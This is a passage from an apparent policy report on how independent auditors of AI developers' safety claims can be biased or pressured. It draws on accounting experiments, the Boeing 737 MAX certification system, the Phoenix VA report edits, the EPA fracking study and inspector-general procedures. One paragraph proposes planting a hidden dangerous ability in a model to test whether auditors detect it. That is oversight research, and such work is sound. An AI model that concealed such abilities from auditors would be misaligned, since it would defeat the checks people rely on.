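In one study, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five short accounts of bookkeeping problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Nine people withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but Moore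 and colleagues did not consider that difference statistically significant.

Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but the pressure was very weak. The client was imaginary, no fee depended on the answer, and nobody had to defend their decision. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might well have more influence. But the study measured responses to a questionnaire, and a real audit has reviewers and legal liability that could reduce the bias.

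The second experiment tested whether people could set their loyalty aside when they were paid to be accurate. Its 112 participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, worked in groups of four: a buyer of a company, a seller, and an adviser to each. After giving their public advice, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to the estimate of a panel of professors. The professors' estimate was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, though they had all read the same documents and a skewed estimate could only lose them the bonus.

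The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they thought the effect was less than $1 million on average. Their estimates were about $3 million to $4 million away from the professors' figure. Someone who underestimates a bias this much can't correct for it by trying harder, and could sincerely sign a declaration of independence that was wrong.

Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. They found no significant effect of pay on the private estimates. This is only weak evidence that a fixed fee doesn't cure bias, because the 56 advisers were divided among six conditions. With about nine advisers in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

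In the third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some talked with them for a few minutes first. The sellers' advisers again gave higher estimates than the buyers' advisers ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Advisers who never met their client were somewhat less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advisers were also overconfident. While 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, only 25% were right.

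These results seem to conflict with the Gujarat trial, where changing the incentives made the same audit firms more truthful. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Once pollution has been measured, an auditor who wants to be accurate can write down the reading, which takes little judgment. Valuing a company involves weighing many uncertain facts, and a person who has argued one side may more easily remember the facts that support it. Gujarat's incentives gave auditors a reason to stop lying, but such incentives would do less for auditors who do not know they are biased.

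The second and third experiments overstate the problem for auditors in one respect, because the participants began as advocates whose job was to help one side get a good price. An outside AI assessor does not begin by arguing for the developer. The two employees on loan to the hypothetical audit team are more like the participants, especially if they had previously defended the safety claim to managers or customers.

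### Internal auditors and their next jobs

An internal auditor's loyalty may depend more on their next job than on their current pay. Many companies use internal audit as a training post for managers. In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) distinguishes people who join the audit team briefly before being promoted elsewhere from career internal auditors, who usually stay. An AI developer would create a similar incentive if it borrowed auditors from its safety group and later returned them.

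Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* that external auditors see internal auditors in training posts as less objective and rely less on their work. This finding concerns independence in appearance. Informed readers discount such audits, but the internal auditors may have been honest.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation*, tested internal auditors' own judgments. When internal audit served as a training post, auditors who reported to senior managers made risk judgments closer to what the managers wanted than did auditors who reported to the board's audit committee. Auditors in training posts also made investment recommendations that were more favourable to management. Contrary to expectations, auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. Having an AI developer's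 internal auditors report to the board may therefore protect some of their judgments but not others.

Training posts also have a benefit. *The value to management of using the internal audit function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018) found in a survey and an experiment that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors in training posts, mainly because they think those auditors have more natural ability. A safety team might likewise fix a fault faster if a respected future colleague found it, but an outside reader would have more reason to worry about what that colleague left out.

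Data from real companies suggest that competence matters at least as much as independence. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) combined survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, with records of alleged fraud, bribery and similar misconduct by executives. The sample had 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. A company whose internal audit quality was one standard deviation above average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have such misconduct, against an overall rate of 9.9%. This estimate controls for the quality of the board, audit committee and external auditor.

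He then separated quality into competence and objectivity, and only competence predicted less misconduct. After a scandal, companies hired more experienced and better certified internal auditors than similar companies did, but they did not improve objectivity any more than those companies did.

Neither result shows that objectivity is unimportant. A survey can record an auditor's certificates much more easily than a finding the auditor chose not to report. The study also counts only misconduct that led to an enforcement action or a settled lawsuit, so a company whose auditors helped hide wrongdoing might appear to have none. And honest executives may be more willing to hire good auditors, which would explain part of the link without deterrence.

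Because *d* and *r* are multiplied, competence and independence should matter most in combination. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), another study of internal auditors, refers to their "joint importance" in its full title.

### Boeing's delegated certifiers

In aviation, company employees have done safety checks for a public authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work to manufacturers. Boeing chose employees who could decide, on the FAA's behalf, that a design met the safety rules. They remained on Boeing's payroll and answered to Boeing managers. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed such people individually and they dealt directly with the agency.

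Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes, and its September 2020 final report included results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

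The survey doesn't estimate how often pressure changed a finding. It recorded only the perceptions of those who answered, and it had no comparison group of certifiers employed by the FAA. An engineer might also feel pressure and not give in. The 29% figure is still worrying, because a regulator would normally rely on complaints to discover undue pressure, and many of the people best placed to complain were afraid to.

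Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person whom a manufacturer selects for this work. The Act also protects their right to talk to FAA staff directly, and prohibits the manufacturer's supervisors from harassing them or interfering with their duties. The manufacturer still pays them. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and the order of layoffs.

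### Why some studies find little effect

Some research on company accounts finds no sign that dependence changes what auditors report. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors who earned more from selling a financially distressed company consulting and other non-audit services were less willing to issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that the company may not survive the coming year. They found no significant link, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the value of pleasing a client.

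That explanation is plausible for a going-concern opinion. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor raised no doubts, investors will notice and may sue. In Gujarat, nobody was likely to discover that an auditor had invented a reading. So a financial tie that does little damage where mistakes soon become public can do great damage where they stay hidden.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Duflo and colleagues compared auditors the factory chose and paid with auditors it neither chose nor paid. In the accounting study, every client paid its auditor, and some auditors earned more from their clients than others. If the audit fee alone makes auditors cautious about upsetting the client, consulting income might make them only slightly more cautious. The study could then find no effect of consulting fees even if auditors with no financial tie to the client would have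 reported differently.

Nobody assigned the consulting fees at random, either. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that affect their chance of survival, and statistical adjustments may not remove all these differences. Any that remain could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence from credit ratings that falls between the two cases. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

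Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can discipline auditors better in a market with a few large firms, but note that reporting has not stayed reliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets. The best guide to whether reputation will discipline AI auditors is probably how soon others would discover their mistakes. An auditor that approves a weak filter will look careless if users break it the next day. But if an auditor wrongly accepts that a model gives no serious help with a biological weapon, years may pass without any evidence either way.

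### Auditing without an agreed measurement

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the auditor and the engineering college could measure the same pollutant in the same way and compare their readings. A second team can verify a model's test score in much the same way. In one respect, this is easier than rechecking a factory, because a saved copy of the model does not change between tests.

But verifying the score does not settle the safety claim, because someone still has to judge what the score implies about the danger, and no instrument measures that. If the auditor accepts the claim and a back-checker rejects it, one of them may be biased, or they may honestly disagree. Paying auditors to match the back-checker would then reward them for guessing its verdict.

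Judgments like these are closer to the ambiguous accounting problems than to a chimney reading, so bias that auditors don't notice may be a bigger danger than deliberate lying. The accounting experiment shows how to measure such bias without knowing the right answer. Researchers could give many assessors the same evidence about a model, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that an insurer had, and compare how often each group accepted the safety claim. A difference between the groups would show the effect of the client.

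It may be hard to recruit enough people who can judge a frontier model's safety evidence. Suppose the effect were again eight percentage points, with the same variation between people as in the accounting experiment, and each person judged five cases. A study would then need about 230 assessors to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Giving each person more cases would reduce that number somewhat, though each case would take time to prepare and read.

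Another method is to create a case where the truth is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Applied to AI, a trusted third party could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, or remove some alarming transcripts from a set of records, and count how many audit teams report the fault. The share that do would directly estimate *d* × *r* for that kind of fault.

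The developer's managers would also have to be unaware that the fault was artificial. If they knew, they would have no reason to resent the auditor for reporting it, and the test would overestimate *r* for real audits. Even then, the estimate would cover only the kinds of fault someone had thought to plant.

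## What do comments, rebuttals and edits do to a report's credibility?

Auditors usually show a draft report to the party they audited before they publish it. That party often knows things the auditors do not, so its comments can make the report more accurate by removing false alarms. But it can also use its comments to weaken the report before anyone else has read it, which lowers *s*, the chance that a real finding survives to publication. Someone who reads only the final version cannot easily tell whether the comments corrected the report or weakened it.

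### From draft to final report

Investigators write a full draft, and colleagues in their own organisation review it. The audited party then comments on the draft. The investigators decide what to change and publish the final report, often with the comments attached.

A representative of the inspector general at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) described this exchange to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the VA is not involved in the initial drafting. It receives the complete draft, comments on the text, and sends an action plan with a timetable for each recommendation it accepts. If it has not fully carried out a recommendation within a year, the inspector general tells Congress.

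The main reason to ask for comments is accuracy. Alexander Jeglic, Canada's procurement ombudsman, told a parliamentary committee (transcript also on openparliament.ca) that he wants to correct factual errors before he finalises a report. He added that his office felt safe relying on a fact when nobody had supplied a contrary one. That is a sensible rule for comments in general, because it requires an audited party to produce evidence rather than just object.

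Comments may also help get faults fixed. *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* (Johnson, Newcomer and Allison, 2015) cites a survey of inspectors general on what helps agencies carry out the inspectors' recommendations. The most common answer, given by 48.9%, was good communication with the agency's managers.

The Yellow Book requires auditors to obtain and report the views of responsible officials on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any corrective action the officials plan. If the auditors disagree with a comment, they must explain why in the report. If the comment is valid and the evidence supports it, they must change the report.

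These rules make rejected comments easier to see than accepted ones. When auditors reject an objection, readers see both the objection and the auditors' answer. If the auditors accept it, they may rewrite the passage, and the Yellow Book does not require them to publish the draft, so readers may not be able to tell that the audited party's objection softened the report.

### Four kinds of change

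In the hypothetical audit of a biological-weapons claim, the six-person team might change its draft in four ways after the developer comments on it.

The simplest edit corrects a fact, such as the number of transcripts. The editing trail (the record of who changed what, and why) then shows that the draft contained an error and that somebody caught it, so a reader who can't see the trail loses almost nothing. But a correction can matter a great deal if it concerns, for example, which version of the model the team tested.

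The developer might also supply new evidence, such as another test in which the model gave no useful help. New evidence can properly change a conclusion. The trail would show that the developer supplied it after reading an unfavourable draft, which gives readers reason to ask how many other tests the developer ran and didn't share. Without the trail, the test looks like part of the team's original plan.

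Redaction removes a passage from the public version but doesn't change the conclusion. If the team marks the gap, even a reader without the record of edits knows that something is missing, but they can't judge whether there was a good reason to remove it. In 2020, the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce complained publicly that the department was using concerns about redaction as an excuse to block the full release of a critical report, according to Nextgov's *'Sharpiegate' probe elicits rebuke from Commerce IG* (2020). The report concerned an unsigned statement in which a federal weather agency rebuked its own forecasters, who had contradicted the president's false claims about a hurricane's path.

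Finally, the team might alter a conclusion without any change in the evidence. For example, it might replace "we could not rule out serious help" with "we found no evidence of serious help". Both sentences could be true of the same tests, but a customer would find the second much more reassuring. Readers need the trail of changes most for this kind of edit, and the trail has to include the reason for it, because the team may have realised that its draft went too far.

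An invented example shows how much a final report can hide. Suppose auditors' drafts contain 100 findings, 80 right and 20 wrong. After honest comments, the auditors drop 15 wrong findings and, by mistake, two right ones. Under pressure, they drop the same 15 wrong findings but also 24 right ones.

| | Honest comments | Comments with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Findings published | 83 | 61 |
| Share of published findings that are right | 94% | 92% |
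| Findings removed | 17 | 39 |
| Share of removed findings that were right | 12% | 62% |

Rechecking the published findings would give nearly the same result whether or not the auditor had been pressured to remove true ones, because removing true findings does not make the remaining ones false. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would catch the pressure only if the checkers also looked for faults that the report left out. A reader with the record of comments and edits could sample the removed findings and check whether the reasons for removing them hold up.

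### The Phoenix waiting lists

In October 2013, Dr Samuel Foote complained to the inspector general's hotline at the US Department of Veterans Affairs about the department's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. His allegations included mismanagement, criminal misconduct and possible wrongful deaths. The inspector general's office, which is part of the department it investigates, published its final report on 26 August 2014. The report confirmed that the Phoenix system had falsified appointment records and that thousands of veterans had waited too long for care.

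On the deaths, however, the office wrote that it was "unable to conclusively assert that the absence of timely care caused the deaths". The Washington Examiner's *IG let Veterans Affairs officials alter report to absolve agency in Phoenix deaths* (2014) reported that staff of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs compared the versions and found this sentence missing from the draft VA had received for comment. Some lawmakers suspected the office of trying to soften an explosive allegation, according to the News Tribune.

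Richard Griffin, the acting inspector general, denied this before the committee. In *Oral Statement of Richard J. Griffin* (Griffin, 2014), he said the sentence summarised what his doctors had found in the case reviews. It replaced an earlier sentence, "The death of a veteran on a wait list does not demonstrate causality." He said his office had made the change on its own initiative and that nobody at VA had suggested the language or the concept. As evidence, he quoted a note written on 22 July, during an internal review, in which one of his senior executives asked whether the office could attribute any deaths to the delays and urged it to say so if it could not.

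About six weeks later, the committee released emails that complicated this account. Military Times (2014) reported that Sloan Gibson, VA's deputy secretary and former acting secretary, had written to Griffin in early August asking him to add findings about the claim that up to 40 veterans had died while waiting for care. Rob Nabors, a White House official monitoring the scandal, also urged the change. After the office revised the report, Dr John Daigh, an assistant inspector general, asked a VA administrator whether the department's leaders had taken "the message on the deaths" well. Gibson thanked Griffin for focusing on the 40 deaths.

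The July note partly supports Griffin, since his staff had raised the question before Gibson's request. But the emails are hard to reconcile with his statement that nobody at VA had suggested even the concept, because Gibson at least asked him to address the subject. The Military Times account doesn't show that Gibson supplied the wording or told Griffin what to conclude. A spokeswoman for the inspector general said that Gibson wanted a thorough report, and that the office added the language because the media had widely covered the alleged deaths. The office might well have written the same sentence without a request from VA, but Griffin made that harder to believe by denying VA's involvement so broadly.

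The wording mattered as much as its origin. The new sentence presented the result of an inquiry, whereas the old one was a general warning about inference. Foote had never claimed that delays caused the deaths, only that patients died while waiting, and he had asked the office to look for a link. Medical experts told Military Times that a disease or injury causes a death, and that a delay in care can only contribute to it. Probably no case could have met the new sentence's standard. When a congressman asked Daigh whether he could conclusively assert that the waiting lists did *not* contribute to deaths, he said no. When pressed, he conceded that they had, according to ABC News' *Phoenix Wait-Lists 'Contributed' to VA Deaths* (2014).

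Gibson still repeated the sentence in interviews as a vindication, and some media reported that it had debunked Foote's allegations. PBS noted that the new VA secretary, Robert McDonald, quoted it in his written memorandum about the report. He must have been responding to a revised draft, because the sentence was not in the first one. Someone comparing his memorandum with the final report would have seen that they agreed and had no reason to suspect that the sentence had been added later.

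### The fracking study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed a headline conclusion much more openly. It had spent several years studying hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. In June 2015, it published a draft assessment for public comment and for review by its Science Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists.

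In the draft, EPA reported that it had found no evidence that fracking had led to "widespread, systemic impacts on drinking water resources in the United States" (National Law Review, *Independent Scientific Panel Faults the EPA's Landmark Hydraulic Fracturing Study*, 2016). The agency went further in its news release the same day, where the subheading read that fracking activities "have not led to widespread, systemic impacts" (APM Reports, 2016). This changed a lack of evidence for such impacts into a claim that there were none.

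The board replied in August 2016 with a 180-page report. It praised EPA's overview of the literature as generally comprehensive but objected to the national conclusion. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA Science Advisory Board raises fresh questions about fracing study*, the board found that EPA had not supported this conclusion quantitatively, and had not made clear which water systems it meant or whether the effects were local or regional. A commentary in Resources accepted part of the criticism but suggested that the board could have been more charitable about EPA's conclusion.

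EPA dropped the sentence from its final report, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (December 2016), which now concluded that fracking can affect drinking water under some circumstances. Thomas Burke, the agency's science adviser, credited the board's review for the change. He said that EPA's scientists had decided they could not support the sentence quantitatively because of "significant data gaps", and that the phrase had also caused confusion (E&E News, *EPA study cites problems, drops 'widespread, systemic' phrase*).

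The new conclusion needs much less evidence than the old one. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that fracking can affect drinking water. EPA would have needed reliable measurements from many places, ideally from before and after drilling, to show that such effects are not widespread. EPA dropped the old sentence without concluding that the effects were widespread, although someone who compared only the two headlines might have thought it had.

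Industry groups condemned the change immediately, even though the record behind it was public. But critics had the old sentence, the board's objections to it and EPA's reason for dropping it, so they could argue about the question that mattered, whether the data supported the sentence. In the Phoenix case, much of the argument was about who had asked whom for what. EPA's public record is also incomplete, since it starts with the June 2015 draft and does not show who chose the original wording.

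The board was also reviewing EPA's work from outside, whereas VA was commenting on a report about its own conduct. The board's closest equivalent in AI would be an outside panel that reviews a developer's risk report, which is the developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. A developer commenting on an auditor's draft is in VA's position, and its suggestions deserve more suspicion than the panel's.

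In both cases, officials reported that they had failed to establish something, and others took this as proof that it was false. Many AI safety claims have the same form. "We found no evidence that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon" may mean that the auditors ran tests that would very probably have exposed such help, or only a few weak ones. If the phrase first appears after the developer has read the draft, the reader should check whether the team also ran better tests. If not, the phrase makes the model sound safer without giving any new reason to think it is.

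### What a published rebuttal adds

An audited party that fails to get a draft changed can still publish a reply. The Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff, included such a reply in its case file IC841. In their draft, the investigators accused David Smith of making false statements in a letter to the committee's chair. They also wrote that he had admitted in an interview to editing a memorandum and making recommendations about its content.

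In *Rebuttal of Mr. David Smith*, Smith identifies the passages he disputes and argues that the investigators misinterpreted both the facts and his answers. He also calls it immaterial whether a single deletion counts as an edit. This helps the reader in a way that a general denial would not, because it separates the question of what Smith did to the memorandum from the question of whether someone who had done that could honestly have written what he wrote in the letter. The investigators might be right about the deletion and still be wrong to call his statement false.

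A rebuttal is most useful when it points to a record that the reader can open. The reply does not settle either question. A reader would need the interview transcript to judge whether the investigators misread his answers, and both versions of the memorandum to judge the deletion. Redactions also hide the memorandum author's name.

The US Justice Department's inspector general published a longer reply with a 1997 report on the FBI Laboratory. In *Comments on the OIG's Analysis of Particular Matters*, the reply sets out disputed findings from the draft report one at a time and responds to each. One finding concerns an explosives examiner whom the inspector general accused of giving inaccurate testimony in the World Trade Center bombing case. This format makes it easy to notice when a response avoids the point. But the writer of a rebuttal also chooses which parts of a draft to repeat, and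 this reply repeats the draft's criticisms of Frederic Whitehurst, who had made allegations against the laboratory.

Even if a body publishes two conflicting versions, readers may not learn why they conflict. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined five of the committee's completed investigations. Investigators from another inspector general's office handled each case and wrote a report, and the person under investigation had ten days to respond. The committee then wrote a final report and attached the investigators' report as an appendix. In four of the five cases, the two reports had different conclusions, and the committee did not fully explain why.

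In one of the four cases, the investigators decided that an official had lacked candour. The committee attributed the official's answers to the four years that had passed since the events, and cleared the official. The two reports relied on different interpretations of the law, which the committee did not discuss. In another case, the committee rejected findings of abuse of authority and inappropriate conduct without explaining why. The differences did not always favour the accused, as the committee once called an allegation fully substantiated when investigators had found it partly substantiated. In the remaining case, the committee agreed with the investigators about one allegation and did not mention three others.

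GAO chose the five cases by judgment, so they don't show how common such differences are. They also don't show that anyone pressured the committee, whose job includes reaching its own view of the evidence. But an official deciding whether to discipline someone cannot tell from these reports which conclusion to rely on. GAO recommended that the committee explain its disagreements, and the council that oversees the committee agreed.

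Before that, the committee had chosen a different remedy. Its lawyer told GAO that the committee had recently decided to have investigators leave out their conclusions about whether allegations were substantiated. That would prevent the confusion, but readers would no longer know when the investigators disagreed with those who judged the evidence.

### Should auditors publish the trail?

The main argument for publishing a report's editing history is that readers could then see any pressure to change it. If VA's inspector general had published the first draft, Gibson's request and the office's reasons along with the final report, nobody would have needed a congressional committee to obtain them. Readers would have learned that VA had asked about the deaths, which does not help Griffin, but also that the office had discussed them before VA asked.

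Publishing a developer's comments should also make false rebuttals riskier. A developer that falsely tells an auditor in private "your test used an outdated model" risks little, because only the auditor can contradict it. If the auditor will publish the comment, former employees, rival researchers and regulators can contradict it too. But this deters only claims that somebody can check. A developer could avoid the risk by writing that the auditor "lacks context", which nobody can disprove. Jeglic's approach of relying on the facts supplied would help here, since an auditor could refuse to change a finding without specific evidence.

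However, drafts are tentative, and readers may think a finding was suppressed when it was dropped because it was wrong. The fracking study gives this objection some support, because EPA's unsupported sentence remained in a public draft for about 18 months and the agency had publicized it. An auditor can avoid much of this harm by publishing the trail only with the final report, with the reason for each deletion shown beside the deleted finding. EPA had a good reason to publish earlier, because it wanted public comments, but most auditors need comments only from the audited party and a few experts.

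Another objection is that people will be less candid if they expect publication. A junior auditor may hesitate to write down a half-formed suspicion, and a developer's engineer may not explain in writing why a safeguard is weak. Johnson and colleagues relied on confidential interviews with inspectors general, agency leaders and congressional staff to get candid answers. That doesn't show how much publication would reduce candour, but it suggests that researchers who know these offices well take the problem seriously.

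Auditors could limit the loss by starting the public record when the draft leaves their office. The audited party's comments and every later change would be public, but the auditors' internal arguments would stay private. This would not have settled the Phoenix dispute, because Griffin's best evidence was an internal note. So auditors would also need to keep their internal records and let a trusted overseer see them if someone alleges interference. Jeff Miller, who chaired the House committee, asked for something close to this when he told Griffin to send the committee all drafts of future investigations.

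The most serious objection is that pressure will move to conversations that nobody records. The public knows about the request only because Gibson and Griffin corresponded by email. Officials who expected publication might have used the telephone. Auditors could log every contact about a draft, including calls, and state in the report that the log is complete. An auditor could still hide a call by omitting it, but that statement would then be false, and the other person on the call could expose it. Many people who would give in to a friendly request would not lie in a report.

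A trail also can't show findings that an auditor never wrote down because they feared a dispute with the developer. It therefore reveals losses in *s* but not in *r*, the chance that an auditor reports a known fault. Publishing the trail could even lower *r* if auditors began to avoid findings that would cause an embarrassing public argument.

An experiment could test how readers would react to a visible trail, which these arguments alone can't show. Researchers could give three groups the same final report on an AI model. One group would see no trail, another a trail of well-founded corrections, and the third a trail in which the developer had real findings removed for poor reasons. The researchers should ask readers how likely it is that each removed finding was right, rather than measure average trust, because readers ought to trust some of these reports less. In the invented example above,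 good answers would average about 12% after honest comments and 62% after pressure. If readers gave similar answers in both cases, publishing the trail would mostly punish auditors for correcting their mistakes.

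## How does an inspector-general referral work, and whom can it reach?

The investigators in the Phoenix case worked for the same department as the officials they were investigating. This is normal for a US inspector general, who audits and investigates a government agency from inside it and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The agency provides the inspector general's office space and equipment, and for about half of inspectors general, the office's funding also comes out of the agency's own appropriation.

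Congress knew this arrangement was risky when it passed the Inspector General Act of 1978. It had found serious mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where people investigating fraud reported to the officials who ran the programmes. Congress kept the auditors inside the agencies but changed whom they answered to. The system now covers 70 federal bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

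### Protections for an auditor inside the agency

The president nominates 35 of the 70 inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation, and agency heads appoint the other 35. Both must disregard political affiliation and choose people for their integrity and their ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigations. A former general counsel of GAO argued that an auditor is more independent the further the appointing official is from the audited body. Critics reply that presidential appointment can make the post political.

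The president can remove the inspectors general he appoints, and agency heads can generally remove the others. In most cases, they must first give Congress 30 days' written notice with a "substantive rationale". A few posts have stronger protection. At an agency run by a board or commission, two-thirds of the board or commission must agree to the removal in writing. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if seven of the nine postal governors agree.

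An inspector general in the executive branch sends the agency head a separate budget estimate. The president's budget must show Congress that estimate beside the amount the president requests, so Congress can see any cut. If the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" the work, the inspector general can say so in the same document. Inspectors general at the larger agencies also have their own appropriation accounts, which makes it harder for the agency to divert the money later.

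Inspectors general hire their own staff and have direct access to the agency's records. They can subpoena documents and put witnesses under oath. The agency head cannot stop an audit or investigation, except in some cases for national security reasons.

The reporting rules protect findings after the office has written them down. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which contains the current text of the Act, each inspector general reports on the office's work twice a year. The agency head has 30 days to pass the report to Congress and may add comments but not alter it. The report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office, including through its budget or by delaying access to information. It must also describe audits that the office closed without publishing. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the inspector general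 reports immediately to the agency head, who must forward the report to Congress within seven days.

Access to records raises *d*, the chance that an auditor finds a fault. Rules on removal and budgets should raise *r*, the chance that the auditor reports the fault. Unaltered transmission raises *s*, the chance that the finding reaches publication. But many of these rules only ensure that Congress learns about pressure on an inspector general. If Congress does nothing, an agency head may have little to lose by applying that pressure.

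### What happens to an allegation

Suppose a federal agency has bought an AI model to help decide benefit claims. An employee suspects that the developer left failed tests out of its safety report to the agency, and that a manager at the agency knew. The employee submits a complaint through the inspector general's website.

When the office receives an allegation, it records it and must protect the employee's identity. It may not disclose information that identifies a whistleblower to Congress or the public without that person's consent. Inspectors general also take requests from Congress and agency heads, and can start work on their own initiative.

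Staff next check whether the allegation concerns their agency, whether it is specific enough to investigate and whether another body should handle it. The inspector general then has wide discretion over what to pursue. The employee's complaint is stronger if it identifies the missing tests and where the agency keeps the developer's original files.

If the office takes the case, it must choose the type of review. The VA inspector general, for example, later audited waiting times at many facilities in one region, inspected access to care at a single facility, and investigated employees at another for allegedly manipulating the figures. In the AI example, auditors might examine how the agency checks all the models it buys, while investigators would try to find out what the manager knew about this one.

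The office can also return a complaint to agency management, which makes sense for a minor problem that managers can fix quickly. It would be a bad choice here because the manager is one of the people accused, and a more senior official might have approved the purchase.

Third, the inspector general can refer the case to another body with authority to act. But the U.S. Code requires the inspector general to report to the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, whenever there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has broken federal criminal law. This threshold is well below proof, so the office would have to refer the case if the developer's files suggested that someone had knowingly deleted the failures.

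The Justice Department can still decline to prosecute. Inspectors general publish the number of people they refer to prosecutors and the number of indictments that follow. When they substantiate misconduct by a senior official, they must also give the dates of any referral and any refusal to prosecute, but the law does not require them to publish the prosecutors' reasons.

If the office completes its own review, it usually sends the agency a draft for comment and then publishes its recommendations. It cannot order the agency to stop using the model. Congress gave the State Department's first inspector general the power to suspend projects, but the official never used it and Congress never gave it to another inspector general, according to Laguarda's *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (2021). An inspector general who ran part of a programme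 would later have to audit their own decisions.

### The Special Counsel route

Federal employees can instead take an allegation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures of wrongdoing and investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. It is separate from the special counsels the Attorney General appoints for particular criminal cases.

The Office of Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that a disclosure reveals a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a danger to public health or safety, or similar wrongdoing. If so, it sends the allegation to the head of the agency concerned rather than investigating it itself. The agency head must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. Agency heads often pass the work to their inspector general, but they do not have to.

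The whistleblower may then comment on the agency's report. The Special Counsel sends the report and the comments to the president and to the responsible committees of Congress, with an opinion on whether the agency's findings appear reasonable. The accused agency thus writes the report on itself, whereas in an ordinary audit the auditor writes the report and the audited party comments on it.

That right is valuable because the whistleblower often knows which records the agency should have examined. In the invented case, the employee could say that the agency interviewed the manager but never compared the developer's report with the original test files. The Special Counsel could then call the findings unreasonable, but could not open the files and finish the investigation. Also, only current and former federal employees and applicants for federal jobs can use this route, so an engineer at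 a private AI company could not.

The Special Counsel's independence has weakened. By law, the president could remove the Special Counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger by email without giving any of these reasons. TRT World's *Trump turns to Supreme Court in bid to fire whistleblower agency head* reported that a judge temporarily restored Dellinger to the post. An appeals court let the dismissal take effect in March, and he dropped his case.

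### Aducanumab

An inspector general's work can move far from the original question, as it did after a request concerning the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services oversees the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because the FDA is part of that department.

In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Biogen later analysed a fuller set of data and reported a benefit in one trial but not in the other. FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the new analysis, and the two prepared a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. In November 2020, the advisers voted on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

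FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a procedure for serious diseases that lets a company show an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit, then confirm the benefit in a later trial. The effect here was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain.

FDA and Biogen shared the analysis and the document that presented it, so FDA staff faced a self-review threat when they judged the application. An internal FDA review found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in the year from July 2019. In a December 2022 report, the staff of two House committees cited this figure and criticised the agency for failing to document its contacts with Biogen properly. Regulators often advise companies on how to test a drug, so close contact is not improper in itself, but without full records outsiders cannot tell whether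 FDA staff were advising Biogen or advocating for its drug.

In July 2021, about a month after the approval, acting commissioner Janet Woodcock asked the inspector general for an independent assessment of whether contacts between Biogen and FDA staff, including any outside formal channels, had broken the agency's policies. She could have relied on the internal review, but critics would have been hard to convince if FDA had cleared itself.

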